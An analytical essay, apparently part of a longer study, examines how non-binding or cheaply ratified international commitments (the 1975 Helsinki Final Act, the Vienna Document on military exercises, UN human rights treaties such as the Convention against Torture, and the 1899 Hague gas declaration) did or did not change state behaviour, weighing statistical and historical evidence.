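Many people in the West thought the Soviet Union had won. According to CEPA, a Washington think tank, the columnist William Safire compared Helsinki to Yalta, the 1945 conference blamed for consigning eastern Europe to Stalin. Ronald Reagan complained of an American "stamp of approval" for Soviet rule. But the signatories also agreed to two clauses that looked administrative. Each government had to publish the text and make it known as widely as possible, and all of them had to meet in Belgrade in 1977 to discuss how they had carried it out.

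### How dissidents used the text

*Pravda* and *Izvestia*, the main Soviet newspapers, printed the Act in full. Soviet citizens could read in an official source that their government recognised their right to know and act on their rights. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and a few fellow dissidents founded the Moscow Helsinki Group to act on those rights. They collected accounts of imprisonment, religious persecution and refused emigration, and sent reports to the governments that had signed the Act. Within a year, activists had set up similar groups in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia. The groups asked the government to keep its own commitments, so they did not have to argue that communist rule was illegitimate.

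In Czechoslovakia, more than 200 people signed Charter 77, a manifesto that accused the government of ignoring its commitments. According to Eurozine's *How the Helsinki Final Act changed my life*, the dissidents reasoned that the government craved Western recognition and saw human rights as an insignificant concession, so they attacked it where it wanted approval. Western newspapers published the manifesto in January 1977, and a wave of repression followed.

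Charter 77 is weaker evidence for the power of a non-binding text than it may seem, because the Charter also relied on the two United Nations covenants on human rights, which are binding treaties. Eurozine gives 13 October 1976 as the date on which Czechoslovakia's Collection of Laws printed the Helsinki text, but the Charter gives that date for the covenants. The Final Act also refers to the covenants, so the dissidents could cite both together. Nobody can say how far they would have got with the Helsinki text alone.

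The reports needed readers abroad. The US Congress set up a commission in 1976 to monitor compliance with the Act, and in 1978 campaigners in New York founded Helsinki Watch, which grew into Human Rights Watch. Engelsberg Ideas' *The Helsinki Final Act* recounts that dissidents compiled thick dossiers of violations. Governments could raise these at the follow-up meetings.

The first of these meetings ran in Belgrade from October 1977 to March 1978, according to a chronology from the Wilson Center. The American delegate, Arthur Goldberg, raised the cases of individual prisoners, which Soviet diplomats called interference. The closing document contained no new promise on human rights, but the delegates agreed to meet again. The Madrid meeting lasted from November 1980 to September 1983, through the Soviet war in Afghanistan and martial law in Poland. It could easily have collapsed, but it survived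 partly because the Soviet government wanted a European conference on military security, and Western governments would agree to one only if it came with further commitments on human rights.

At the third meeting, held in Vienna from November 1986 to January 1989, governments agreed on a procedure for pursuing individual cases. Any signatory could ask another about its treatment of a person or group, and the government it asked had to reply. The Soviet Union agreed to this after its diplomats had spent a decade calling such questions illegitimate.

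### Entrapment and the spiral model

Scholars of norms call what the dissidents were attempting "entrapment". A government makes a promise to gain something, such as recognition or trade, and repeats it because disowning it would put the gain at risk. When critics quote the promise back, the government has to argue about whether it is keeping its word, and can no longer easily argue that the standard does not apply. If it makes a small concession to quiet them, the critics use the concession to demand more.

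This works only while the government still wants something from its audience. By August 1975 the Soviet Union already had its text on frontiers, and it could have ignored the Belgrade follow-up meeting if it had wanted nothing else. But it also wanted Western credit, technology and arms talks.

Thomas Risse, Stephen Ropp and Kathryn Sikkink built entrapment into a wider theory, the spiral model, in their 1999 book *The Power of Human Rights*. The model has five phases:

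1. Repression. The government abuses its citizens, and little information reaches the outside world.
2. Denial. Campaigners abroad publicise the abuse, and the government rejects the criticism as foreign interference.
3. Tactical concessions. To relieve the pressure, the government frees some prisoners or signs a declaration, without meaning to change much. Domestic critics use the opening to organise.
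4. Prescriptive status. The government accepts the norm as valid, ratifies treaties and changes its laws.
5. Rule-consistent behaviour. Officials follow the norm as a matter of routine.

The third phase matters most for low-cost commitments, because an insincere promise can then have effects that its maker did not intend. In *The socialization of international human rights norms into domestic practices*, Risse and Sikkink describe how networks of campaigners put the government on the international agenda, lend legitimacy and some protection to its domestic opponents, and press it "from above" and "from below" at once. Leaders need not believe in the norm at this stage. Risse and Sikkink expect them to bargain and adapt at first, argue seriously only later, and act from habit last.

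Events after Helsinki only partly fit the model. The communist governments made their concession at the start, in exchange for assurances about borders, before they faced much of a campaign. Most of them then returned to repression and denial. Czechoslovakia reached the last two phases only after its communist government had fallen, so critics outlasted that government rather than trapping it into respecting rights.

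This is the usual pattern. Risse and Börzel (2012), in *Human Rights*, report that in the original case studies, improvements under authoritarian governments almost always came through a change of regime, with Morocco the one exception. They also accept statistical findings that ratifying a treaty does not by itself bring compliance. Their revised model adds that pressure works better on states that are materially weak or socially vulnerable, meaning they care about their standing among other states. Governments with enough prestige can defend themselves with a counter-argument, as Soviet officials did when they pointed to Western unemployment and presented jobs and housing as the rights that counted.

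These conditions help explain why the same text had such different effects. Czechoslovakia's leaders badly wanted Western recognition. The Soviet Union was far less vulnerable to material pressure, and for its first decade as a signatory it mostly jailed people who quoted the Act. But these conditions are loose enough to fit almost any outcome after the fact, and no one measured Czechoslovakia's social vulnerability in 1975 and predicted Charter 77 from it.

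### Did the Act help to end communist rule?

Daniel Thomas (2001) makes the boldest claim for the Act. In *The Helsinki Effect*, he argues that its human rights norms contributed directly to the demise of communism by changing what East and West negotiated about and by giving opposition groups a common platform. He had developed the argument in *The Helsinki accords and political change in Eastern Europe*, his chapter on Poland and Czechoslovakia in the 1999 volume. Risse and Sikkink list both countries among the well-publicised "success stories", which makes them favourable cases for the argument.

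The fate of the Soviet monitoring groups counts against him. The police arrested Orlov in February 1977, and a court later sentenced him to seven years in a labour camp and five in internal exile. Arrests and forced emigration had left the Moscow group with only three active members by September 1982, when they dissolved it. At that point, the Act seemed to have exposed the groups' members to prison and changed nothing.

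Rival explanations for the fall of communist governments in 1989 focus on the Soviet Union. Its economic growth had slowed for years, the price of oil collapsed in 1986, and the war in Afghanistan dragged on. Mikhail Gorbachev, who took office in 1985, loosened censorship and later declined to use force to save allied governments, although his predecessors had done so in Hungary in 1956 and Czechoslovakia in 1968. If he had sent tanks to Prague in 1989, Charter 77 could not have stopped them. The timing favours this account, since governments with very strong and very weak oppositions fell within months of one another.

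Albania and Romania offer a rough comparison. Albania refused to take part in Helsinki, and its communists still lost power by 1992. Romania signed, but Nicolae Ceaușescu ruled harshly until a violent uprising removed him in December 1989. Signing was therefore not necessary for communist rule to end, and it did not guarantee milder government in the meantime. However, Albania's rulers fell after those of its neighbours, whose collapse probably helped to bring them down, so the Albanian case does not show, against Thomas, that the whole wave of collapses would have happened without Helsinki.

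Thomas's defenders have two good replies. First, repression did not end the opposition everywhere. Charter 77 kept working until 1989, and one of its first spokesmen, Václav Havel, became president that December. Second, economic decline can explain why communist governments were in trouble, but not why the people who replaced them had spent years demanding civil liberties in terms that Western governments recognised.

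They can also argue that Helsinki influenced Gorbachev's choices. He wanted Western cooperation, and his diplomats at Vienna proposed a human rights conference in Moscow. Western governments made their agreement conditional on better Soviet conduct. Between late 1986 and early 1989 the Soviet government ended the internal exile of the physicist Andrei Sakharov, freed many political prisoners and stopped jamming Western radio stations. The monitoring groups had demanded these changes, so a sitting government did give way while critics held it to its word. Gorbachev also had domestic reasons for the changes, and he might have made them even if Brezhnev had never gone to Helsinki.

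The evidence supports a narrower claim than Thomas's. The Act helped dissidents to organise and be heard abroad, and it probably shaped which concessions Gorbachev made and when. It is harder to show that the Act contributed much to the collapse itself, because the decisive step was Moscow's refusal to use force, which can be explained without the Act.

Most assessments published for the fiftieth anniversary were more favourable than this. Bond (2025), in *The Helsinki Final Act at 50*, credits the Act with a key role in ending the Cold War, but concedes that European governments have since sidelined the OSCE, which grew out of it. Engelsberg Ideas calls the Act a masterpiece and notes that Henry Kissinger, an early critic, eventually recanted. The Sakharov Foundation's *The Helsinki Accords* is gloomier, and quotes Ford's warning that history would judge the conference by "the promises we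 keep". Unlike the critics of 1975, the writers of 2025 know that communism fell, and this hindsight may make the Act look more powerful than it was.

### The military strand

The Act also contained a chapter on military exercises, whose history is easier to follow because its promises included specific numbers. These promises were confidence-building measures, which War on the Rocks (2026) defines as voluntary, non-binding steps to reduce secrecy and ease communication between rivals. Such measures aim to prevent accidental war without limiting either side's weapons. The Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963 was an early example, and some analysts now propose similar measures for American and Chinese AI.

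Rivals share an interest in announcing military exercises, because a government that plans no attack loses little by doing so and gains if its neighbours do not mistake the exercises for an invasion. This resembles the stag hunt, where non-binding messages can help. Even so, the first promises were weaker than those in later texts. The signatories accepted notification on "a voluntary basis", could choose whether to invite observers, and exempted most of the Soviet Union, which had to announce only exercises within 250 kilometres of its European frontiers.

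| Text | Exercises that governments must announce | Means of checking |
|---|---|---|
| Helsinki Final Act, 1975 | Over 25,000 troops, 21 days ahead | Observers, if the host invites them |
| Stockholm Document, 1986 | From 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, 42 days ahead | Observers at larger exercises; inspections that the host may not refuse, up to three a year |
| Vienna Document, 1990 | As in 1986 | As in 1986, plus a yearly exchange of data on forces and visits to verify it |
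| Vienna Document, 2011 version | From 9,000 troops or 250 tanks, 42 days ahead | As in 1990, with further visits and contacts |

This looks like a ratchet, and like Watson's model of partners who start small and raise the stakes, but the path was less orderly than that model requires. In 1981 the Soviet Union announced a large exercise, Zapad-81, but left out its size, which the Act required it to give. Watson would expect such a breach to halt the sequence, but governments went on to negotiate tighter rules.

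The biggest step also came after a change of leader. Soviet governments had long refused inspections on their territory as a form of spying, but Gorbachev's government accepted them in 1986. American officers inspected a Soviet exercise near Minsk the following summer. Because of the earlier promises, a conference was already meeting and had a draft to consider when Gorbachev was ready to agree, though the promises did not force him to. This effect was modest but useful, since political openings can be short.

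The reversal was gradual as well. In 2007 Russia suspended its participation in the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, a binding agreement that limited tanks and other heavy weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The Vienna Document* (2023) notes that this made the document more important. Russia then found ways around it. In 2017 it declared 12,700 troops for another Zapad exercise, just below the 13,000 at which it would have had to invite observers, but Western governments suspected the number was far larger. In February 2022 Ukraine used a procedure in the Vienna Document to ask about the Russian forces massing on its border. Russia did not attend the meeting called to discuss them, and invaded within days.

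Russia refused to share data almost a year later, in a letter that Ukrainska Pravda's *Russia refuses to disclose information about its armed forces to OSCE* (2023) dates to 16 January 2023. According to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Kremlin refuses to disclose military data to OSCE members* (2023), the Russian delegate, Konstantin Gavrilov, blamed the Czech Republic's decision to suspend its commitments towards Russia, Ukraine's refusal to take part in the 2023 exchange, and the failure of Bulgaria, Poland and France to invite Russian inspectors. A Russian official told TASS, a state news agency, that Ukraine's army might use the data. The Czech and Ukrainian decisions came before Russia's, in July and November 2022, but both were responses to the invasion.

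Russia still claimed that it "does not renounce its obligations" (Rosa Hernández, 2023). As with Ukraine's "suspension" of the landmine treaty, the wording suggests that the Russian government saw some value in appearing to accept the norm, but the claim gave Russia's neighbours no information about its army.

A binding treaty might not have done better. Russia withdrew from the treaty on conventional forces in 2023, and NATO members then suspended it. The United States had left the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed surveillance flights, in 2020, and Russia followed in 2021. The Arms Control Association describes the Vienna Document as the only remaining piece of the system that limited or monitored conventional forces in Europe after the Cold War. This non-binding document outlasted the treaties, but partly because a government can stop complying with it without having to withdraw.

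### Answers to the five questions

1. *What did governments promise, and at what cost?* On human rights, the communist governments paid almost nothing in 1975 beyond the cost of printing the text. They gave up few options. The cost of being caught started near zero, because nobody had appointed a monitor, and rose once dissidents appointed themselves. There was nothing to ratify.

2. *Who joined, in what order, and were critical states among them?* All 35 signed on the same day, so there was no cascade and no tipping point. The Soviet Union, the critical state, was there from the start because it had wanted the conference. Helsinki therefore offers no support for the idea that norms tip at one third of states.

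3. *Did a forum or monitor keep the promise alive?* Yes, and this is the clearest lesson of the case. The follow-up meetings gave dissidents a date to prepare for and governments a reason to read their reports. Neither would have achieved much without the other.

4. *Did later steps become costlier and more binding?* They became costlier but stayed political. The military texts grew more demanding until Russia abandoned them in practice. On human rights, the signatories promised free elections in Copenhagen in 1990, and in Moscow in 1991 they agreed that human rights were not exclusively an internal affair, which settled the old conflict between Principles VI and VII. By then, however, most of the communist governments that had exploited the conflict were gone.

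5. *Did conduct change, compared with what would have happened anyway?* For the first decade, hardly at all on human rights, and the people who invoked the Act suffered for it. The Soviet releases of 1986 to 1989 are the best evidence of real influence, though Gorbachev might have ordered them anyway. The military promises did open exercises to inspectors for about three decades. They did nothing to stop Russia from attacking Ukraine in 2014 and 2022, in breach of the principle on frontiers that Soviet leaders had gone to Helsinki to obtain.

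## Human rights treaties that cost little to ratify

The dissidents behind Charter 77 cited the Helsinki Final Act alongside two United Nations covenants, which are binding treaties. If the Final Act failed to protect people because it had no legal force, human rights treaties should have done better. The treaties are also easier to study, because countries joined them at different times and some never joined, so researchers can compare countries. All 35 governments signed the Final Act on the same day. Researchers have been comparing countries' treaty records for more than twenty years, and for much of that time they disagreed about whether countries that ratified became less abusive or more.

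### From the Universal Declaration to the Convention against Torture

The UN General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights on 10 December 1948. Forty-eight states voted for it, none voted against, and eight abstained, including the Soviet Union, Saudi Arabia and South Africa. The declaration prohibits torture in a single sentence, and no government had to ratify it. Governments then spent 18 years on a binding version, which they split into a covenant on civil and political rights and another on economic, social and cultural rights. The General Assembly adopted both in 1966, and they entered into force ten years later, once each had 35 ratifications.

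The covenant on civil and political rights repeated the rule against torture, and a non-binding UN declaration expanded it in 1975. In December 1984 the General Assembly adopted the Convention against Torture, which entered into force in June 1987. It defines torture as severe physical or mental pain that officials inflict intentionally, for instance to get a confession or to intimidate someone. Member governments must make torture a crime, teach police officers and prison staff that it is illegal, and provide compensation for victims. They must also prosecute or extradite any suspected torturer they find on their territory, wherever the crime took place.

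This sequence looks like a ratchet. The convention's drafters built on the earlier texts, which they cited in the preamble, but that doesn't show that governments joined because of anything they had accepted in 1948, when most of today's UN members did not yet have a vote.

Membership in these treaties still grew quickly. In *Human Rights in a Globalizing World*, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) count 124 parties to the Convention against Torture by 2001, 147 to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, and 191 to the later Convention on the Rights of the Child. They also show that the share of states with a reputation for repression had grown since the 1970s.

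### Why ratification can be nearly free

Governments rarely enforce human rights treaties. One reason, according to Hathaway (2002) in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?*, is that torturing prisoners at home doesn't damage other countries the way breaking a trade agreement hurts their exporters, and other states can't retaliate in kind. They can raise tariffs in response to a trade violation, but no government would threaten to abuse its own citizens in response to torture elsewhere.

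Monitoring relies largely on what governments report about themselves. Members of the Convention against Torture send periodic reports to the Committee against Torture, ten experts elected by the member states, who comment on the reports. According to Hathaway, governments regularly failed to meet even minimal procedural requirements in such systems and suffered no penalty. The committee can consider a complaint from another state only if the accused government has accepted Article 21, and a complaint from an individual only if that government has accepted Article 22. Vreeland (2008) notes in *Political Institutions and Human Rights* that many more dictatorships joined the convention than accepted these articles.

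A government can also attach a reservation, a statement that it does not accept some part of a treaty. Saudi Arabia joined the convention on discrimination against women in 2000 on the condition that it need not observe any term that conflicts with Islamic law. When the United States ratified the Convention against Torture in 1994, it promised to prevent cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment only to the extent that its constitution already prohibited such treatment. It also declared that the main articles were not self-executing, so people cannot rely on them directly in American courts. China opted out of the procedure that lets the treaty's committee investigate systematic torture.

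Governments take into account that the convention's optional parts are more demanding than the convention itself. Hathaway studied countries that scored at least 6 on a ten-point scale of democracy, counting each country once for every year. Those with the least torture had ratified the convention in 49 per cent of cases, and those with the most torture in 51 per cent. For Article 21, the figures were 42 per cent and 2 per cent. Other governments could therefore learn almost nothing about how a country treated its prisoners from its ratification of the convention, but a good deal from its acceptance of Article 21, as the signalling models predict.

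### The first estimates

Hathaway's study covers 166 countries over nearly forty years and five subjects: genocide, torture, fair trials, civil liberties, and the share of women in parliament. To measure torture, she graded the US State Department's annual country reports on a five-point scale. Countries that had ratified a treaty usually had better average scores than those that had not. Because they might have scored better anyway, she used regression analysis to control for their wealth, level of democracy, wars, population, dependence on aid and previous year's score, along with fixed differences between countries. She then checked whether scores improved with the number of years since ratification.

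Countries that ratified the treaties mostly did not have better records than expected. Only one of her eight main tests of worldwide treaties gave a statistically significant result, and it showed that countries that had ratified the Genocide Convention had worse records than expected. When she removed the controls for fixed differences between countries, that result disappeared, and a similar negative result appeared for the Convention against Torture. The absence of any improvement is therefore a firmer finding than the apparent harm.

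Full democracies that ratified the relevant treaties had less genocide, more civil liberty and more women in parliament than Hathaway's model predicted, but they also had more torture. Most of the good results disappeared when she included less complete democracies.

To explain these patterns, Hathaway argues that ratification both creates a legal duty and lets a government announce its good intentions. If nobody checks whether the government performs the duty, it can win approval for the announcement alone, and campaigners may then press it less. In the threshold model, such a signature would have a negative carry-over. In a shorter essay for the *Wilson Quarterly*, Hathaway named Algeria, China, Colombia, Mexico, Peru and Turkey among the countries that had ratified the Convention against Torture despite well-documented abuses.

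Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui studied 153 states from 1976 to 1999. They graded each state's use of murder, torture, disappearance and political imprisonment from 1 (systematic) to 5 (rare). They also counted how many of six main human rights treaties each state had ratified and how many international non-governmental organisations its citizens belonged to. They used ordered probit, which estimates how each factor changes a state's chances of receiving a higher or lower grade.

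Each additional treaty moved a country towards more repression (coefficient −0.069, standard error 0.02). For an autocracy with typical links to international organisations, the predicted chance of "widespread repression", the middle grade, was 28 per cent with no treaties and 42 per cent with all six. More memberships in international organisations moved countries towards less repression. Among autocracies with all six treaties, the predicted chance of widespread repression fell from 46 per cent with no such links to 37 per cent with strong ones.

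In what Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call the paradox of empty promises, governments ratify human rights treaties without meaning to comply, but ratification makes the norm harder for anyone to reject, and campaigners then use the norm to press for real change. Their study tests the entrapment argument from the Helsinki case on most of the world's countries.

The regression supports only part of the argument. Countries with more international memberships behaved better, but this benefit applied whether or not they had ratified the treaties, so the regression doesn't show that treaties gave campaigners their leverage. The count also includes far more than human rights organisations, since citizens of the best-connected country belonged to 3,127 bodies. A government that represses less will probably let its citizens join more of them. The evidence that treaties do harm is also weak. When the analysis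 let the average grade differ from year to year, the coefficient halved to −0.034, with a standard error of 0.024, which is too close to zero to count as evidence of harm.

### Why a dictator who tortures would sign

Hathaway's explanation assumes that someone abroad rewards governments for ratifying. According to the political science blog The Monkey Cage (2010), Beth Simmons and others objected that Western states would have little reason to reward such obvious insincerity, and that there is no evidence that dictatorships receive anything for signing. Researchers therefore began to look for domestic reasons why dictatorships ratify.

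Vreeland compared how often governments joined the Convention against Torture between 1985 and 1996. Democracies that did not torture joined at the highest rates, but among dictatorships, those that tortured more were more likely to join. On one of his two measures of torture, no dictatorship without torture ratified in any year, while 3.4 per cent of those with occasional torture and 5.8 per cent of those with frequent torture did so each year.

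James Vreeland explains both the use of torture and the signing of the UN Convention against Torture by whether a dictator shares power. Where there is one party or none, people are so afraid that few oppose the government openly, so it needs to torture fewer of them. It also has no wish to appear softer by signing. A dictator who allows several parties faces more dissent and punishes some of it with torture. But he also needs to give those parties something, and signing a weakly enforced treaty is a concession that constrains him little. Augusto Pinochet of Chile legalised opposition parties in 1987 and signed the convention that year.

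Hollyer and Rosendorff (2011) argue that a dictator signs the Convention against Torture and then openly violates it to frighten the opposition. Because the treaty exposes him to prosecution if he loses power, signing it shows that he intends to stay in power whatever that takes. A weaker dictator, who might have to leave office, would not take the risk. In signalling terms, the dictator ties his hands by committing himself to repression. They find that governments that tortured more were more likely to sign in the following year, and that opposition activity fell in states that signed and rose in those that did not.

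Opponents may grow quieter because they have won a concession or because they are afraid, so the fall in opposition doesn't settle which explanation is right. Chile fits Vreeland's account better. Pinochet ratified the convention in 1988, lost a referendum on his rule that October, and left office in 1990.

But Hollyer and Rosendorff are right that signing could later have serious consequences for a leader. British police arrested Pinochet in London in October 1998 at the request of a Spanish judge. In March 1999 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that he had no immunity for torture committed after Britain, Chile and Spain had all joined the convention. The British government sent him home in 2000 on grounds of ill health, and he died without being convicted. Being caught would have had almost no consequences for Pinochet while he ruled, and they grew only after he lost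 the power to control the courts.

### Where people at home can use the treaty

In *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009), Simmons gave the fullest reply to the pessimists. She thought they were looking for an average effect across countries, even though a treaty could not work the same way in all of them. Because foreign governments seldom enforce these treaties, she argued, the pressure to comply must come from people inside the country. Ratification can put a subject on the national agenda, give lawyers a rule to cite in court, and help campaigners recruit supporters by showing that the government has already accepted their claim.

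How hard people push for the rights in a treaty depends on what they could gain and on their chance of success. People in stable democracies already have most of these rights, so they gain little from another treaty. People in stable autocracies could gain a great deal, but the courts obey the government and protest is dangerous. Simmons therefore expected treaties to matter most in countries between the two, where there are some elections and some independent judges but people cannot take their rights for granted.

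She tested this for treaties on civil rights, women, torture and children. Because countries choose whether to ratify, she first estimated how likely each was to do so from factors such as its legal tradition and its neighbours' decisions. Improvements were clearest in the middle group. For torture, ratification made little detectable difference in stable democracies or stable autocracies, but practices improved in countries with some experience of democratic government.

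Other researchers agree that domestic institutions matter but disagree about where treaties help. Eric Neumayer, whose results Vreeland reports, found that the Convention against Torture could help in democracies but seemed to increase violations in dictatorships. Hathaway found good results in full democracies, where Simmons expected little effect. Powell and Staton's *Domestic Judicial Institutions and Human Rights Treaty Violations* (2009) adds that courts also affect who joins. A government that expects its judges to enforce the convention knows that ratifying will constrain it, so it should either stay out or comply. Ratifying while continuing to torture is attractive mainly where courts are weak. If so, ratification places few constraints on the governments whose conduct most needs to change.

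### The selection effect

Countries that ratify a treaty differ from the others before they ratify, which is a problem for every estimate described so far. Suppose, as an invented example, that 50 mild governments each torture 10 people a year and 50 harsh ones each torture 50. Forty of the mild governments and ten of the harsh ones ratify a new treaty that has no effect. The average among ratifiers is then (40 × 10 + 10 × 50) ÷ 50 = 18 victims a year, and the average among the others is (10 × 10 + 40 × 50) ÷ 50 = 42. Comparing the two averages would wrongly suggest that the treaty spared 24 people a year per ratifying country.

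The same error can also make the treaty look harmful. If ten mild governments and forty harsh ones ratify, as in Vreeland's dictatorships, the averages swap and the treaty appears to cause 24 extra cases a year. Comparing mild governments only with mild ones, and harsh only with harsh, removes the false effect, because mild governments torture 10 people and harsh ones 50 whether or not they ratify. But researchers can't directly observe whether a government is inclined to be mild or harsh.

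Daniel Hill tried to separate the effects of treaties from the traits that lead states to ratify them in *Estimating the Effects of Human Rights Treaties on State Behavior* (2010). He matched country-years in which a treaty was in force with others that had seemed about equally likely to ratify, based on factors such as their institutions and past conduct. After matching, the convention on discrimination against women was still associated with better treatment of women, but the Convention against Torture and the covenant on civil and political rights were associated with worse records.

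Governments that seem similar can still differ in how willing they are to be bound by treaties. In *The Informative Power of Treaty Commitment* (2013), Yonatan Lupu inferred this willingness from the many other treaties each country had joined or avoided, then matched countries on it. He still found a benefit for women's rights, but no significant effect in either direction for the other two treaties. This suggests that at least some of the harm reported in earlier studies was due to the kinds of government that ratified.

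The women's convention may do better because discrimination in schools, jobs and the law is easy to see and few rulers depend on it to stay in power, whereas torture happens in secret and some rulers do depend on it. Lupu's second study from the same year, *Best Evidence*, supports the point about secrecy. He found that the covenant on civil and political rights improved respect for freedom of speech, association, assembly and religion, but had no such effect on torture or killings. The closure of a newspaper, for example, is easier to prove than the torture of a prisoner.

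Even these results depend on having measured the relevant differences between countries. The *Human Rights Treaties Project*, an unpublished reanalysis of Hill's work, states its causal assumptions formally and calculates how much an unmeasured difference could distort each estimate. It generally finds no effect of the treaties, and where one does appear, a modest unmeasured difference could often explain it. Matching countries more closely on known characteristics is therefore unlikely to settle whether the treaties have an effect.

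### Changing standards of accountability

Christopher Fariss questioned the data behind these studies, nearly all of which measure repression from the annual reports of the US State Department and Amnesty International. In *Respect for Human Rights Has Improved Over Time* (2014), he argued that the people who write these reports have come to look harder for abuse, look in more places, and count more kinds of treatment as abuse.

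Suppose a government tortured 100 people in 1980 and monitors learned of 30. It ratified the Convention against Torture in 1990. In 2000 it tortured 60 people, and monitors learned of 45. Torture fell by 40 per cent, but reported torture rose by half. A researcher who relied on the reports would wrongly conclude that the government tortured more people after ratifying.

Hathaway thought that any reporting bias ran against her finding, because she noticed that the State Department treated countries more gently just after they ratified. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui checked for bias by taking a random sample of 15 countries and comparing how much the State Department wrote about torture three years before and three years after each ratified. They saw no systematic increase, but in the 14 countries for which they give figures, the average length rose from about 256 words to about 551, and the text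 grew longer in 11 of them. Reports may have been getting longer everywhere, regardless of ratification, which is the kind of general increase Fariss had in mind. Countries also had more treaties in later years, so reporting that grew stricter over time would make treaties look harmful. That apparent harm should shrink once researchers allow for differences between years, and it did in Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui's analysis.

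To correct for the change, Fariss built a statistical model that estimates a government's true respect for rights, which no one observes directly, from several sources at once. Some are grades based on the annual reports, and the model allows the standard behind these to shift from year to year. Others are lists of events such as mass killings, which historians revise as evidence comes to light, and the model holds their standard constant. His corrected scores show that respect for human rights has improved since the 1980s and that countries that ratified the Convention against Torture have better records than those that did not. His later article, *The Changing Standard of Accountability* (2017), extends the work to other UN treaties and again finds a positive relationship between ratification and respect for rights.

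The corrected scores reverse the sign of the correlation, but they don't remove the selection effect. In a passage that The Journalist's Resource quotes, Fariss writes that governments that protect rights may be more likely to ratify, or the treaty may have some effect, or both. He claims only that the convention "is not merely cover for human rights abusers".

Critics have raised two objections to the correction for stricter reporting. David Cingranelli and Mikhail Filippov argued in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?* (2018) that the upward trend comes almost entirely from the data on mass killings. When they replaced the grades for torture and other lesser abuses with random numbers, the model still produced the same trend, and when they gave every source similar weight, the improvement disappeared. If they are right, the corrected scores mostly track the decline of massacres and are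 a poor guide to what a treaty on torture achieved. Chilton and Posner accept the scores for the sake of argument but raise a different problem. Ratifications and human rights scores have both risen for decades, and any two quantities that rise together will be correlated, so researchers could mistake a general improvement for an effect of treaties.

### What holds across methods

The evidence that ratification makes governments more repressive is weak. The result was not robust in the original studies, disappeared when Lupu used matching, and reversed when Fariss's scores were used. The claim that ratification by itself makes governments markedly less repressive is no better supported, because the most favourable results are correlations.

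Most methods support the narrower claim that when a treaty helps, it does so through people inside the country who can use it, and that it helps more with abuses they can prove. Simmons's regressions and Lupu's work on evidence support this directly, and Neumayer's results are consistent with it. These studies differ on how democratic a country has to be, and the best estimates of the effect on torture remain close to zero. A country with independent judges and active campaigners may also have been about to improve anyway, and none of these methods can fully separate the treaty's contribution from theirs.

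The findings also limit the shallow-agreement argument of Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, who expected governments to join mainly when they already complied. This describes democracies fairly well, but not the dictatorships that practised torture before joining and continued afterwards. Complying would have required these governments to change a great deal, but they were willing to join because they expected nobody to enforce the treaty.

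### Answers to the five questions

1. *What did governments promise, and at what cost?* The Universal Declaration asked for a vote in favour, while the covenants and the Convention against Torture created legal duties. A government that meant to ignore those duties paid almost nothing on ratifying, and could exclude the most inconvenient ones with a reservation. The cost of being caught usually stayed low, but Pinochet's arrest shows that it could rise steeply for a leader who had lost power.

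2. *Who joined, in what order, and were critical states among them?* Many of the worst offenders joined, unlike the main military powers in the landmine case, so a long membership list misleads here for a different reason. The idea of a critical state also fits this norm poorly. A country that stops torturing is no less safe because its neighbour continues, so no single absence defeats the purpose for everyone else.

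3. *Did a forum or monitor keep the promise alive?* The UN committees did so on paper, with self-reporting and no penalties. National courts and campaigners did more where they were free to work.

4. *Did later steps become costlier and more binding?* Yes, but mainly for volunteers. A protocol of 2002 lets international experts visit prisons and police stations, which is far more intrusive than anything in the 1984 text, and roughly half as many states have joined it as have joined the convention. Like Articles 21 and 22, it is optional, so governments with the most to hide can remain members of the convention and avoid it.

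5. *Did conduct change, compared with what would have happened anyway?* Probably for women's rights and some civil liberties, and probably in some countries that were partly democratic. For torture in stable autocracies, there is no good evidence that it did.

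## The ban on chemical weapons, from 1899 to Syria and Ukraine

Unlike a state that learns of torture abroad, an army attacked with poison gas can retaliate in kind. The threat of retaliation has therefore crudely enforced the ban on chemical weapons for most of its history, even when there were no inspectors. The ban is also the best-known case in which states made a promise that required almost nothing of them and later adopted a treaty that made them destroy whole arsenals. But the promise dates from 1899 and the treaty took effect in 1997, so it is far from obvious that the promise did much to bring about the treaty.

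### A promise about a weapon that hardly existed

At a peace conference in The Hague in 1899, delegates drew up three declarations on new methods of war. The one on gas, reproduced in the ICRC's *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, committed governments not to use projectiles "the sole object of which is the diffusion of asphyxiating or deleterious gases". It applied only in wars between its members and stopped applying once a non-member joined either side.

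No army had gas shells when delegates agreed to ban them in 1899. The political scientists Richard Price and Nina Tannenwald write in *Norms and Deterrence* that the delegates accepted the ban largely because they didn't think it mattered much. The United States refused to join. Its naval delegate, Alfred Thayer Mahan, argued that nobody could judge a weapon that hadn't been built, and he saw no logic in sparing soldiers from gas while navies were free to drown a ship's crew with a torpedo.

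*The Chemical Weapons Taboo* (Price, 1997) begins its argument with the 1899 declaration. The declaration put gas in a category of its own before any army could get used to it, and it gave later diplomats a text to cite. When governments agreed to new bans in the 1920s, they could tell themselves they were reaffirming an old rule. Price and Tannenwald think they probably would not have agreed otherwise. Price calls the result a taboo and stresses how much of it came about by accident.

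However, a legal note in lagen.nu's *Hague Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases* describes the declaration as applying much older customary rules against poison to one kind of weapon. The same conference also prohibited poison in its general regulations on land warfare. If the gas declaration had failed, diplomats in the 1920s could have cited that prohibition instead.

### Ypres

On 22 April 1915, near the Belgian town of Ypres, German troops opened more than 5,000 cylinders and let the wind carry about 150 tonnes of chlorine into the French lines. French and Algerian soldiers died or fled, leaving a gap several kilometres wide. Germany claimed that it had kept its 1899 promise not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread gas, because a cylinder is not a projectile. The previous autumn, it had exploited the words "sole object" by firing shells that contained shrapnel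 as well as an irritant.

The drafters prohibited only a particular way of delivering gas, so their precise wording left an excuse for gassing people by other means, even though precision is supposed to make a breach harder to excuse.

Britain followed by releasing chlorine at Loos in September 1915, and by 1916 both sides were firing gas shells of the kind they had renounced. On a strict reading, the declaration stopped binding anyone in April 1917, when the United States, which had not joined it, entered the war. By common estimates, gas killed about 90,000 soldiers and injured more than a million.

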